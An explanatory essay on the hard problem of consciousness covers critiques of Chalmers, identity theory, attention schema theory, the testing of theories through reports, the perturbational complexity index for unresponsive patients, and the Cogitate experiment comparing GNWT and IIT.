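Baetu asks whether Chalmers has found any feature that sets consciousness apart. He treats Chalmers's criteria as diagnostic tests for problems that no mechanism can solve. A good test should give a positive result for consciousness and a negative result for the things that biologists have already explained. Baetu examines three criteria from Chalmers's 2010 book *The Character of Consciousness* and finds that all of them fail.

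The criterion closest to the original argument is that experience can't be defined by its function. Baetu first asks whether this is true of consciousness. Blindsight suggests that the brain can perform some visual functions without experience, but people with blindsight still bump into things. The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz reviewed several such conditions and found that none of the patients "can live by implicit processing alone".

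Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), according to which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, take this as evidence that consciousness has a function. Baetu thinks neither side has proved its claim. The patients' poor performance may be a separate effect of the brain damage, and even if someone managed well without experience, experience might still have a function in other people. Similarly, geneticists sometimes disable a gene and see no difference because another gene compensates for the loss.

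This is a good objection to anyone who uses blindsight to show that experience does nothing. It is less clearly an objection to Chalmers, who wrote in 1995 that experience might well have a function. He claimed that having this function is not what "experience" means, and experiments on patients can't easily refute that.

Baetu's example of a false positive is sunburn. Ultraviolet light causes inflammation, more blood flows to the skin, and the skin turns red. Doctors use the redness to measure the inflammation, but it probably has no effect in the body. So the redness has no function in Chalmers's sense, yet the extra blood explains it. A side effect can even be easier to explain, because researchers don't have to work out how it affects the mechanism that produced it.

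Another of Chalmers's criteria is that we can explain all the functions associated with experience and still ask why experience accompanies them. Baetu doubts that everyone would agree. According to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness is identical to a system's integrated cause-effect structure. Its supporters would say that explaining the right kind of integration explains consciousness, and that asking for more is a conceptual mistake.

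The argument also seems to give a false positive for sunburn. In the 1960s immunologists could explain some of what happens in burnt skin, such as how its cells control their genes and make proteins, but not why sunburn accompanied these activities. Later researchers found that the activities help cause the inflammation. Baetu concludes that a question of this form can look as open as the one about consciousness and still turn out to have a mechanistic answer.

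But the immunologists' account was incomplete, whereas Chalmers says that even a complete account would leave the question about experience open. Once we know that inflamed skin contains more blood, and that blood absorbs green and blue light more strongly than red, we can't sensibly ask why the skin reflects redder light than before. The only question left is why red light looks the way it does, which is a question about experience. The same reply works against Baetu's other use of sunburn. The redness may have no function, but the light that skin reflects is still a matter of physical structure, and Chalmers always allowed that mechanisms can explain structure.

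Chalmers's remaining criterion concerns who can observe the data. Only I can directly observe my own pain, but anyone can observe how I behave, and he thinks that mechanisms can explain only what anyone can observe. Baetu replies that the two kinds of data overlap. For example, experimenters show people very faint stimuli and ask them either to say whether they are aware of anything or to guess. People often guess better than chance even when they say they are aware of nothing. Anyone can check this difference between the two results, and it is also evidence about experience.

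Baetu also compares how people measure pain and sunburn. A patient rates pain from 0 to 10 by how it feels. A doctor rates sunburn by looking at it and choosing one of four grades, from no redness to violet skin with swelling, a judgement that depends on the doctor's experience of colour. Neither can tell from the experience alone whether other people will agree. Doctors largely agree with each other, and with instruments, about redness. Pain ratings agree much less well with other measurements, although painkillers lower them and some patterns of brain activity predict them. So people have to find out by research how much they can learn about the world from an experience.

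All this shows that an experience can carry information about skin, but it doesn't explain why there is an experience. Baetu admits that explaining a phenomenon does not explain the method used to measure it. Template copying, for example, explains how cells replicate DNA, but not how Meselson and Stahl told heavy DNA from light. He thinks this makes consciousness less special, because every science has the same problem with its methods. But a physicist can explain how a centrifuge and a camera work, whereas if experience is the measuring instrument, explaining the instrument is the hard problem.

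### Could anyone know this in advance?

Baetu concludes that people's intuitions about what mechanisms can explain are unreliable before the research has been done. He does not claim that consciousness can be explained mechanistically, so one part of Chalmers's argument still holds. If neuroscientists explain how people tell colours apart, remember them and talk about them, they won't automatically have explained why colours look like anything. Crick and Koch seem to have accepted this when they put off the problem of qualia.

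It is much harder to be sure that no account of the brain could ever explain experience. We would have to know that zombies would still be conceivable to someone who understood the brain completely, and nobody understands it that well. In 1952 a chemist who knew all the ingredients of DNA could easily have conceived of a molecule made of them that could not be copied. A year later, someone who knew the structure and the pairing rules could see how each chain would determine its partner.

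Chalmers replies that the chemist was missing a fact about structure, and everyone could see that such a fact might explain copying. He thinks no further fact of that kind could explain experience. This is a serious reply, but it depends on his claim that physical accounts yield only structure and dynamics, and on his assumption that experience is something more. Supporters of IIT reject the assumption because they think experience is a kind of structure. Dennett rejects it because he thinks experience is a set of functions, however it may seem to the person who has it.

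## Identifying experience with a brain process, or explaining the belief in it

Physicalists who accept that nobody can deduce an experience from facts about neurons have two options. They can say that experience is identical to a brain process, as water is to H₂O, and that nobody has to explain why a thing is itself. Or, instead of explaining experience, they can explain why people believe they have it.

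### The case for identity

In the 1950s the philosophers U. T. Place, Herbert Feigl and J. J. C. Smart proposed that sensations are processes in the brain. According to *Kripke on Mind Body Identity* (2015), identity theorists of this kind thought the idea that pain is the firing of C-fibres was no more problematic than the idea that lightning is an electrical discharge. Scientists would have to find out whether the claim about pain was true.

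*Theoretical Identities as Explanantia and Explananda* (Morris, 2011) quotes the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's summary of the main argument for identifying experience with a brain process. A correlation "cries out for an explanation", and an identity can provide one. On this argument, there is H₂O wherever there is water because water is H₂O, and a person has pain whenever they are in a certain brain state because pain is that brain state. Asking why water is H₂O makes no more sense than asking why Cicero is Tully, which is another name for the same Roman.

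The philosopher Ned Block adds that identities let us explain things we otherwise couldn't. Physicists can explain why H₂O molecules form a lattice when they slow down. To explain why water freezes when it gets colder, we also need to know that water is H₂O, that temperature is the average energy of moving molecules, and that freezing is the formation of a lattice. Kim objected that this only describes the same fact in different words. Block answered that someone can know that a lattice formed without knowing that anything froze, so in one sense the freezing needs its own explanation.

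Kripke's objection about pain is harder to answer. In *Naming and Necessity* (1980) he argued that a true identity could not have been false, so if pain is C-fibre firing, neither could occur without the other. Identity theorists therefore have to explain why it seems so easy to imagine them apart, and Kripke's explanation for heat doesn't work for pain.

Block (2002), in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, suggests a different explanation. He can think of the cramp in his leg as a sudden contraction of a muscle, or attend to how it feels and think of it as this thing in his leg. These are two concepts of the same cramp. Someone could likewise have a scientific concept of a brain process and a second concept of the same process that depends on having the experience.

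Block uses this to answer an argument by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jackson imagines Mary, a neuroscientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees red, she learns what seeing red is like. Jackson concluded that there are facts beyond the physical ones. Block thinks Mary gets a new concept of a fact she already knew.

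If he is right, pain and C-fibre firing would seem separable even if they were identical, so their seeming separable doesn't refute the identity. But Block still finds the identity at least as puzzling as the original problem, and compares us to people before Einstein, who had no way to see how mass and energy could be the same thing.

### Whether an identity would close the gap

Block and Stalnaker (1999), in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap*, argued that the facts about water and life can't be deduced from physics by reasoning alone any more than the facts about experience can. For example, physics doesn't rule out "ghost heat", a nonphysical kind of heat that exists alongside molecular motion. We reject it because the world is simpler without it. If scientists could identify heat with molecular motion without a strict deduction, they shouldn't need one to identify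 experience with a brain process.

Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, agree that scientists rely on simplicity to find out what the world contains. But someone who already knew every physical fact, and knew that there was nothing else, could rule out ghost heat. Chalmers and Jackson think this person could also work out everything about water, heat and life if we told them where they were and what everybody's experiences were like. If the person could not work out those experiences from the other facts, then experience is different from water, heat and life.

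Chalmers and Jackson illustrate this with Mark Twain, the pen name of Samuel Clemens. A sceptic might accept that Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn* under that name, and that people talk about Twain today because of what Clemens did, but still insist that Twain never existed. There is nothing left for this sceptic to deny. But someone who accepts every fact about C-fibres and denies that their firing is pain does seem to be denying something.

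So we would have to add the identity between pain and C-fibre firing to the facts about neurons as an extra assumption. A dualist would instead add a law of nature that C-fibre firing produces pain. The identity theorist believes in fewer kinds of thing than the dualist, which is an advantage, but leaves just as much unexplained. Chalmers and Jackson say that such an identity might bridge the explanatory gap but would not close it.

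Morris points out that this won't persuade identity theorists who think we can't deduce even that water is H₂O. He also thinks they go too far in saying that identities can never be explained, since one identity can follow from two others. But this helps little with pain, because if pain is C-fibre firing because pain is some third thing and that thing is C-fibre firing, we can still ask why the third thing hurts.

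### How biologists identified genes with DNA

Genes went together with protein as regularly as with DNA, so biologists needed more than correlation to conclude that genes are DNA rather than protein.

Avery's group changed this by showing that DNA, like genes, can cause an inherited difference. This gave biologists a good reason to identify genes with DNA before anyone could explain how DNA was copied. Block and Stalnaker are therefore right that scientists can reasonably accept an identity before they can deduce everything from it, but the evidence in this case was about what DNA does.

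*The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground* describes a pattern of argument that the philosopher David Lewis applied to the mind. It fits the gene well:

1. A gene is whatever causes inherited differences and gets copied along with its changes.
2. DNA does these things.
3. Therefore genes are DNA.

Avery's experiments supported part of the second premise, and the double helix and its later tests supported the rest. The conclusion is only roughly true, because Mendelian genes don't correspond neatly to stretches of DNA. Chalmers and Jackson don't think this matters, since people can often apply a concept correctly without being able to define it. Philosophers have failed for decades to define knowledge, but they can tell that someone who is right by luck doesn't know. Similarly, a biologist who understood everything a piece of DNA does could usually tell whether to call it a gene.

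Lewis's argument would work for pain too, if "pain" just meant whatever state results from injury and makes people pull away and complain. Block rejects this kind of definition because he thinks pain is more than its causal role. He therefore can't identify pain with a brain process the way biologists identified genes with DNA. Interventions could rule out some brain processes, as Avery's enzymes ruled out protein, but they could not show whether the remaining process is the pain or merely produces it. To decide between those two possibilities, Block has to rely mostly on simplicity.

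### Laws and theories of consciousness

Chalmers and Jackson objected that an unexplained identity works just like a law. Schurger and Graziano (2022) similarly argue, in *Consciousness explained or described?*, that most theories of consciousness in neuroscience are really proposed laws.

Schurger and Graziano use "law" to mean a description of how things regularly go together, and "theory" to mean an explanation of why they do. Newton's law of gravity states how strongly two masses attract each other, but not how one can pull on another across empty space. Einstein explained this by proposing that space-time can curve. Newton's law and Einstein's theory both make correct predictions, so a successful prediction doesn't turn a law into a theory. Schurger and Graziano also use the example of heating milk, which reduces disease. That regularity is a law in their sense, and the explanation is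 that the germs can't survive the heat.

They apply this distinction to three well-known accounts of consciousness. The first is global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT). Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a standard model of consciousness*, explain it with the example of someone looking at an apple. Signals about the apple compete with other signals in the brain. If they become strong enough, they take over a network of long connections, mostly between the front of the brain and the parietal cortex, farther back. Systems for speech, movement, memory and decisions can then all use the information, so the person can name the apple, reach for it or remember it. According to GNWT, the information is conscious because it is available to all these systems.

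According to GNWT, the workspace can hold only one interpretation at a time, which explains why people see an ambiguous drawing of a cube in one way and then the other, but never both at once. The theory also explains the attentional blink, in which people miss the second of two items that appear in quick succession. But Schurger and Graziano say that it doesn't explain why information in the workspace should feel like anything. They note that blinking your eyes also affects what you see, and nobody thinks that explaining blinking would explain visual experience.

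Integrated information theory (IIT) starts from experience. Its supporters think introspection makes it certain that experience is unified and richly varied. They infer that a conscious system must combine a lot of information into a whole, and they measure how far it does so with a quantity called phi. According to IIT, a system is more conscious the more phi it has, and has no experience if its phi is zero. This implies that some very simple systems are highly conscious, which IIT's supporters accept. In practice nobody can calculate phi for a whole brain.

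IIT has helped researchers develop a test for whether patients who cannot communicate are conscious, based on the complexity of their brain activity. Schurger and Graziano reply that the test might be detecting perception or attention, since no known brain injury removes experience and leaves everything else intact. Even patients with blindsight lose more than experience. A patient might guess the angle of a bar fairly well but be unable to tell a square from a rectangle. If phi tracked experience perfectly, we would still not know why it did.

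According to higher-order theories, which the philosopher David Rosenthal helped to develop, a mental state is conscious if the person represents themselves as being in it. The brain might register a red light, but the person would experience it only if their brain also represented that they were seeing red. Some supporters add that the prefrontal cortex forms these representations, but this could be false even if the rest of the theory is true. Schurger and Graziano call this kind of theory a law too, because it doesn't explain why representing a state should make it feel like something.

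The line between laws and theories is less clear than the example of gravity suggests. Newton's law explains the tides and planetary orbits, and Einstein did not explain why mass curves space-time. Whether something counts as an explanation depends on what it is meant to explain. Schurger and Graziano accept that GNWT may be a good theory of how the brain processes information, so their objection is the one Chalmers made about the 40-hertz theory.

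### How attention schema theory explains the belief in experience

Schurger and Graziano think that attention schema theory (AST), which Graziano helped to develop, is a real theory. It has four steps:

1. The brain strengthens some signals so that they get more processing and have more effect on behaviour. This is attention, an ordinary physical process.
2. To control its attention, the brain builds a model of it, the attention schema.
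3. The model is simplified. It represents what attention does but leaves out the neurons that do it.
4. When people think or talk about their own minds, they rely on this model, so they believe they have something inside them that takes hold of objects and has no physical details.

In *Consciousness and the attention schema*, Graziano (2020) explains the second step by comparing attention with an arm. The brain keeps a model of the arm's shape, position and likely movements, which is why people can say where their arm is with their eyes closed. If the model persists after an amputation, the person feels a phantom limb. The brain apparently has no such model of its own blood flow, so nobody can sense it by introspection.

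If awareness comes from a model of attention, awareness and attention should usually occur together but sometimes separately, and psychologists have found that they do. In one experiment, people concentrating on a basketball failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through the game. In others, something drew people's attention although they reported no awareness of it, and they were much worse at controlling that attention, for example at sustaining or suppressing it, than when they were aware. This fits the idea that awareness is part of a control system, but it doesn't show that the system also produces the belief in experience.

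Schurger and Graziano count AST as a theory because it tries to explain something people believe and say. People can't make a claim about themselves unless their brains contain information to base it on. So if the brain contains a model that describes attention as a nonphysical power, that would explain why people claim to have such a power. We don't have to accept, without further explanation, that experience appears at some point in the process.

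But the fourth step is incomplete, because missing detail alone can't explain why people think their minds are nonphysical. The model of the arm leaves out muscle attachments and proteins, yet people don't conclude that their arms are nonphysical. In *What makes us so certain that we're conscious?*, Graziano accepts that a model of attention is not enough. A machine whose model recorded only where its attention was pointing would report those locations but not claim to be conscious. A machine would claim to be conscious if its self-model described it as conscious, even if it had no attention at all.

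So AST's explanation depends on what the human attention schema contains, which Schurger and Graziano list among the things nobody yet knows. In Machamer and colleagues' terms, AST is still a sketch of a mechanism.

### Replies to the critics

A common objection to AST is that it explains why a machine would say it was conscious, but not how a brain is conscious. Graziano replies that even if people do have experience, they believe they do only because their brains contain the information that they do. Since the brain's models are never completely accurate, the consciousness people think they have must differ from whatever they really have. Answering "I know I have a feeling because I feel it" only repeats the claim.

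This is a good reason to think people are wrong about some features of experience, but it doesn't show that they have no experience. In Graziano's own example, people believe there is a hamburger in front of them because of a simplified model in the brain, and there usually is a hamburger.

Other critics think Graziano concedes too much. Dennett and the philosopher Keith Frankish defend illusionism, the view that experience as people usually think of it doesn't exist and that the brain misleads them into thinking it does. They ask why Graziano doesn't call consciousness an illusion. He doesn't mind the label but prefers "caricature", because a caricature is a distorted picture of something real, in this case attention.

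Schurger and Graziano admit that AST has a different target, but say that science can advance this way. They imagine ancient scholars debating how the sun's fire goes out every evening and is relit every morning. One of them, Jake, suggests that the fire never goes out and the earth is turning. The others could accuse him of changing the subject, but he would still be right.

The comparison is less convincing for pain. Jake can separate how the sun looks from what it does, but Kripke argued that nobody can separate how pain feels from what pain is. An illusionist has to deny Kripke's claim, and the story about the sun gives no reason to deny it.

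Schurger and Graziano also compare experience with ghosts. If we had a complete explanation of why people believe in ghosts, and every attempt to detect one had failed, there would be nothing left to explain. Graziano and colleagues point out that many people once believed that minds send out a force through the eyes, but experimenters looked for it and found nothing. They concede that it may be impossible to test for experience in this way, and suggest that this is why scientists still believe in it. But failing to detect something is evidence against it only if the search would probably have found it.

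Supporters of IIT object instead that they are proposing an identity between consciousness and integrated information, so there is no law to explain. Schurger and Graziano answer that an identity needs data from outside observation, which scientists can collect for water but not for consciousness. They also doubt that introspection can supply the missing data. Someone who looks at a face can describe the face, but not how they became conscious of it. When people say that their consciousness is unified, they may mean only that its contents are.

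The doubt about introspection is reasonable, but the demand for outside data seems too strong. It would also count against the correlations researchers find between experience and the brain, which rely on what people report, and Schurger and Graziano accept that those correlations could support laws. A better reply to IIT, from Chalmers and Jackson, is that the identity might be true and still be an unexplained assumption.

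### Changing the question

Geneticists also made progress by changing the question. They asked how cells copy specific differences, such as the one that gives a fly white eyes, without first settling what life is. But copying was part of what people had always wanted to understand about life. Biologists went on to study metabolism and development as separate problems, and didn't conclude that either was an illusion.

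Explaining why people believe they have experience is a similar step if researchers treat it as one part of the problem. Chalmers himself has posed this question, which he calls the meta-problem of consciousness. But Schurger and Graziano want to redefine consciousness so that explaining the belief is the whole problem. The equivalent in genetics would be to explain why people believe that children resemble their parents, without explaining the resemblance.

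Illusionists could answer that experience, as people usually conceive of it, is more like Driesch's entelechy, which biologists rightly gave up without finding it. Chalmers would repeat that the entelechy was only a hypothesis, whereas experience is the thing that needs explaining. We can't tell from the history of biology which of them is right.

A successful version of AST would not settle this either. Chalmers already accepts that scientists could explain everything people say about consciousness without mentioning consciousness itself, so he should expect some theory like AST to work. But if AST explained his belief that he has experiences equally well whether or not he had any, it would be hard to see how the belief could be evidence for them. He could answer that his evidence is the experience itself, but an illusionist would not accept that answer.

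This is less of a problem for identity theorists, because they think experience is a brain process and can therefore help cause the belief. They might even find AST useful. The philosopher David Papineau traces the explanatory gap to an intuition that mind and brain are separate, which he thinks persists even when people have evidence against it. That intuition could arise because the brain represents its own attention as something nonphysical. Experience would then be real and physical, but people would find this hard to believe because of how their brains represent it.

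## How far experiments have moved from correlation towards mechanism

Both sides of that dispute need experiments. Identity theorists have to know which brain process to identify with an experience, and supporters of AST have to find the attention schema. Searle's three stages (correlation, cause and theory) are a rough measure of how far the experiments have got. Geneticists had completed the first two stages for DNA, at least in bacteria and phages, before anyone proposed the double helix. Consciousness researchers have plenty of correlations and some evidence about causes, but they still disagree about which correlations matter.

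### Measuring experience

When Avery's group added DNA to rough bacteria, anyone could see whether smooth colonies had grown. Consciousness researchers can't see another person's experience, so they usually ask people what they saw, or have them press a button, and compare the responses with brain recordings.

If researchers compared people looking at a face with people looking at a house, a difference in brain activity might come from the experience of seeing a face, or only from the different light reaching the eyes. Binocular rivalry helps separate these explanations. Researchers show the face to one eye and the house to the other, and people report that what they see switches between the two. The pictures never change, so activity that changes with each reported switch must have more to do with what the person sees than with the pictures themselves.

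Miller (2014), in *Closing in on the constitution of consciousness*, points out that rivalry experiments have found a wide range of such activity. Some of it probably comes before the experience and helps cause it, such as a shift of attention from one picture to the other. Some probably comes afterwards, such as recognising the face or deciding to press the button. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of recordings from electrodes inside the skull, reports that after thirty years of mapping, researchers still do not agree even on whether the NCC includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

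The P300 shows how a promising correlate of consciousness can fail. This brain wave is recorded from the scalp about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus. It is small or absent when people miss the second of two items in the attentional blink, as expected if it marked conscious seeing. But *Illuminating consciousness* (Murray, Dzirasa and colleagues, 2026) reports that it can also occur without awareness. It may have more to do with evaluating what one has seen.

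Researchers have tried to remove some of this extra activity by not asking for reports. They first look for an involuntary sign that tracks what people say they see. For example, when each eye is shown stripes drifting in a different direction, the eyes tend to follow whichever stripes the person is seeing. After checking this against reports, researchers can infer what people see from their eye movements while they simply watch.

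According to Murray and colleagues, these no-report experiments typically link awareness to areas towards the back of the cortex, whereas experiments with reports typically link it to frontal areas. Some of the frontal activity may therefore come from reporting. But people who don't have to report a face can still recognise it and think about it, so the design doesn't remove everything that follows the experience. It also still depends on reports indirectly, because researchers had to check the eye movements against what people said.

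### A dilemma about testing theories

In *Falsification and consciousness*, Kleiner and Hoel (2021) argue that relying on reports creates a problem for almost every theory of consciousness. An experiment records a dataset, *o*, which includes brain data and reports. A theory predicts a set of experiences the person could be having, pred(*o*), from the brain data. The researcher infers which experience the person actually had, inf(*o*), from the reports. The theory has failed if inf(*o*) isn't in pred(*o*), for example if it predicts from a scan that someone is seeing a cat when the person reports a dog.

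Suppose that, in an experiment where the theory succeeded, the person's brain were replaced with something that gives exactly the same reports but works differently inside, such as a computer simulating the brain. Researchers would infer the same experience, because the reports would be the same. But if the theory bases its predictions on how a system works inside, it will predict a different experience for some replacements. That prediction would contradict the inference, so the theory would be false. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that if reports and inner workings can vary independently, any theory that says even a little about experience is false before anyone tests it.

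Someone could avoid this by tying the theory's predictions strictly to the behaviour that researchers use to infer experience. But then the predictions could never conflict with what researchers infer, so no experiment could count against the theory. Kleiner and Hoel think behaviourism does this, and arguably global workspace theory and AST do too.

An earlier version of the argument targeted only IIT. Any network with feedback loops can be replaced by one that produces the same outputs but sends signals in only one direction, and according to IIT the second network has no experience. Mallatt replies that one-way networks are so inefficient and fragile that natural selection would never produce such a brain. This is a good reason not to expect such brains in nature, but it doesn't answer Kleiner and Hoel, who need only a system that somebody could build.

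A supporter of IIT could instead deny that the replacement's reports are true. That seems reasonable, since we trust people's reports partly because we know from our own case what it is like to make them. But researchers would then need a reason, independent of the theory they are testing, to trust one system's reports and not another's. Kleiner and Hoel do not claim that experiments can never refute a theory, and the problem is less pressing when researchers study healthy adults, whose brains are much alike. It becomes serious when the systems are very different, so correlates found in people do not settle which animals or machines have experience.

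Avery had no such difficulty. He didn't need a theory of the gene to tell a smooth colony from a rough one.

### Changing the brain to see what happens

Researchers can test for causes by stimulating or silencing part of the brain. Miller notes that magnetic pulses through the skull can immediately disrupt what a person sees during binocular rivalry. Injuries are a natural version of the same test. People with damage to certain visual areas stop experiencing colour, and Mallatt mentions that some deny that colours exist. By contrast, people can lose much of the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, and remain conscious.

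These cases are good evidence that some parts of the brain matter for particular experiences and others don't. Chalmers has warned against relying too much on evidence from injuries, because a damaged brain is wired differently, so activity that is enough for an experience in an injured brain may not be enough in a healthy one.

Miller raises a further problem, which even perfectly precise interventions might not solve. He distinguishes activity that merely accompanies or supports an experience from activity that constitutes it, meaning activity that is part of the experience itself. If silencing some neurons makes an experience disappear, they may only have supported it. Shutting your eyes makes you stop seeing the room, but your eyes don't constitute the experience, since you can see rooms in dreams. If the experience continues, the silenced neurons may still have been part of what constituted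 it, because other neurons can do the same job.

Miller compares the usual strategy to Jenga, in which players take blocks out of a tower until it falls. Researchers would silence one correlate after another until the experience disappeared, and whatever they could not remove would be the minimal set that Koch's definition of an NCC requires.

A made-up case shows why this set could be wrong. Suppose neurons in groups B and C can each constitute an experience of red, and group A only supplies them with signals. A researcher silences B, and the person still sees red because of C. Silencing either A or C while B is silenced makes the red disappear. The researcher concludes that the minimal set is A and C, which wrongly includes A and leaves out B.

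Combining silencing with stimulation might help. If a researcher silenced A and stimulated C directly, and the person still saw red, then A had only been supplying input to C. The researcher would also have to silence the neurons that C sends signals to, in case their activity, rather than C's, constituted the experience. Miller thinks such combinations could identify some of the activity that constitutes an experience, but not all of it.

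In *Explanation in the Science of Consciousness*, Klein, Hohwy and Bayne (2020) object that the search for NCCs assumes that experience is put together from separate contents, each with its own correlate. They suggest that researchers look for difference-makers instead, by asking which changes in the brain would change whether a person is conscious, or what the person is conscious of.

In Kornberg's experiments, the enzyme needed all four units, but of the ingredients he varied, only the template affected the proportions of bases in the product. Similarly, a small change in the brain that makes red things look green tells researchers more about seeing red than an anaesthetic that removes all experience does.

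But looking for difference-makers does not solve Miller's problem, because changing the light that reaches the eye can also turn an experience of red into one of green, and the light is not part of the experience. Once biologists understood base pairing, they could see which parts of a cell constitute the copying of a sequence and which only supply materials, so they never needed a separate test. For consciousness too, it may be impossible to finish the second of Searle's stages without making progress on the third.

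### A test for patients who cannot respond

Doctors want a measure of consciousness that doesn't depend on reports. Some patients with severe brain injuries open their eyes but show only reflexes, and a patient who can't move or understand speech might still be conscious. The perturbational complexity index (PCI), which IIT helped to inspire, is one of the most accurate tests available.

*Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients Using the Perturbational Complexity Index* (Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues, 2020) describes how the index, PCI, is measured. Researchers send a magnetic pulse into the cortex and record the response with 60 electrodes on the scalp. From this they estimate which places in the cortex responded at each moment over the next 300 milliseconds, and write the result as a grid of ones and zeros. A computer then measures how far the grid can be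 compressed. If only one spot responds, or if large areas all respond in the same way, the grid is repetitive and compresses well, so PCI is high only if the response is both widespread and varied.

Researchers set the PCI cutoff at 0.31 using 150 people who could say, at the time or later, whether they had been conscious. It separated the conscious from the unconscious perfectly. The conscious group included people who did not respond while dreaming or under the anaesthetic ketamine but afterwards reported vivid experiences. So PCI doesn't simply measure whether someone can respond.

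The researchers then tested 81 patients, 38 of whom were minimally conscious, meaning that they sometimes showed purposeful behaviour. PCI was above the cutoff in 36 of those 38 (94.7 percent). Sinitsyn and colleagues used the same cutoff on a separate group in Moscow and detected 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients (92 percent). With so few patients, one more miss would have lowered that figure to 83 percent.

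The patients who showed only reflexes are harder to interpret. PCI was above the cutoff in 9 of 43 in the earlier study and 4 of 11 in Moscow. Those above the cutoff may have been conscious but unable to show it, or the test may have been wrong, and nobody could check by asking them. Six months later, Sinitsyn and colleagues had information on three of the four Moscow patients. One had become minimally conscious and the other two had not improved.

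Measuring PCI involves an intervention, since researchers disturb the brain with a pulse and record its response. But they use the pulse to measure how complex that response is, not to switch consciousness on or off. The evidence linking complexity to consciousness is still a correlation, which researchers originally established through people's reports.

Researchers have made some progress in explaining the complexity itself. In *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity*, Rosanova, Fecchio and colleagues (2018) traced these patients' simple responses to moments when neurons briefly fall silent, as they do in deep sleep. The silence interrupts the chain of activity that the pulse sets off. In *Whole-brain models to explore altered states of consciousness from the bottom up*, Cofré, Herzog and colleagues (2020) propose simulating the whole brain from known facts about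 its wiring and neurons, then checking whether the simulation reproduces measurements such as PCI. If this worked, it would explain why complexity falls when people lose consciousness, but not why complex activity should be felt.

### The Cogitate experiment

PCI can suggest whether someone is conscious, but not what they are conscious of. GNWT and IIT both make predictions about the contents of consciousness, but for years their supporters mostly ran separate experiments and found support for their own theory. In 2018 the neuroscientist Lucia Melloni and others began planning a joint test, according to The New York Times (2025). It was an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories and neutral researchers agree on an experiment before anyone sees the results. The group, the Cogitate Consortium, published its plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing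 contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023).

The results appeared in *Nature* two years later as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). The team studied 256 people with three recording methods. They scanned 120 with fMRI, which follows blood flow and shows fairly precisely where activity occurs. They recorded 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the brain's magnetic fields and is better at showing when activity occurs. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls for medical reasons. These electrodes show precisely both where and when activity occurs, but they cover only parts of the brain.

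All participants did the same task. They saw faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, one at a time, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and pressed a button when they saw a particular target. In some blocks the targets were a face and an object, so participants had no reason to report anything about the letters. In other blocks the roles were reversed. Researchers could therefore study the response to things that people saw clearly but did not need for the task. In a separate experiment, they used a surprise memory test to confirm that people were conscious of these things too.

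The two sides had registered three pairs of predictions:

| Question | IIT | GNWT |
|---|---|---|
| Which areas carry information about what the person sees? | Mainly the back of the cortex | The prefrontal cortex has to be among them |
| How long does the activity last? | At the back, for as long as the person sees the picture | In the prefrontal cortex, a short burst when the picture appears and another when it disappears |
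| Which areas work in synchrony? | Early and later visual areas, for as long as the person sees the picture | Later visual areas and the prefrontal cortex, briefly |

To answer the first question, the researchers trained a computer program to tell from the recordings what someone was looking at. It could tell faces from objects more than 95 percent of the time using the implanted electrodes at the back of the brain, and about 70 percent of the time using those in the prefrontal cortex. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Both theories can accept this result. But each face also pointed left, right or forward, and people could see which. The program could identify the direction with about 95 percent accuracy from the electrodes at the back, but did no better than guessing from those in the prefrontal cortex. With MEG, its accuracy for the prefrontal cortex was 35 percent, barely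 above the 33 percent expected from guessing, and even that may have been signal leaking from areas farther back.

On the second question, only 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the brain recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture was shown, but this was enough to meet the criterion that IIT's supporters had agreed to. Of the 53 electrodes that responded mainly to faces, only 8 showed sustained activity. Information about which way a face was pointing also faded after half a second, even when the face stayed on the screen longer.

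GNWT did worse here. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts. Many responded when a picture appeared, but not in the predicted way when it disappeared. The same analysis found pairs of bursts in visual areas, so it could detect them.

Neither theory passed the registered test of synchrony. Early and later visual areas did synchronise, but only briefly and at lower frequencies than IIT's supporters had predicted. The implanted electrodes showed none of the synchrony GNWT predicts between the later visual areas and the prefrontal cortex. Another measure, which compares how the strength of two signals rises and falls, did show brief connections of the kind GNWT predicts, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had not registered that analysis as the deciding test.

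Ferrante and colleagues did not declare a winner. IIT did somewhat better on a simple count, but the predictions it passed are not very distinctive. Many theories imply that the back of the cortex carries information about what people see, and some also imply that activity there lasts as long as the experience. The prediction about synchrony was more specific to IIT, and it failed.

### How the two sides replied

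IIT's supporters said that the results supported their first two predictions, and that the third may have failed for technical reasons. Only 12 of the implanted electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The researchers had also included electrodes with only brief activity, which makes sustained synchrony harder to find. The supporters also suggested that they might have predicted the wrong frequency. The shortage of electrodes is a weakness in the test. Changing the predicted frequency afterwards is less persuasive, unless a new experiment confirms it.

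In their reply, *GNW theoretical framework*, GNWT's supporters say that the bursts when pictures appeared came at the predicted time, however long the picture lasted and whether or not it mattered for the task. They add that every picture was clearly visible, so the experiment could not test GNWT's most important predictions, which are about how conscious and unconscious processing differ.

Ferrante and colleagues deliberately chose visible pictures so that nobody could blame a failed prediction on a weak signal. This made the test good at exposing failed predictions but poor at finding the neural correlates of consciousness (NCC), because a brain area that responds to a visible face might respond in the same way to one that the person doesn't notice. They say that finding the NCC was not their aim.

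GNWT's supporters have also revised their account of the missing second burst, and now say it should occur only if the person is aware of the picture disappearing. They may be right, since people waiting for the next picture may pay little attention to the gap. But the person's experience clearly changes when a face gives way to a blank screen, and the supporters had agreed beforehand that the workspace would register that change.

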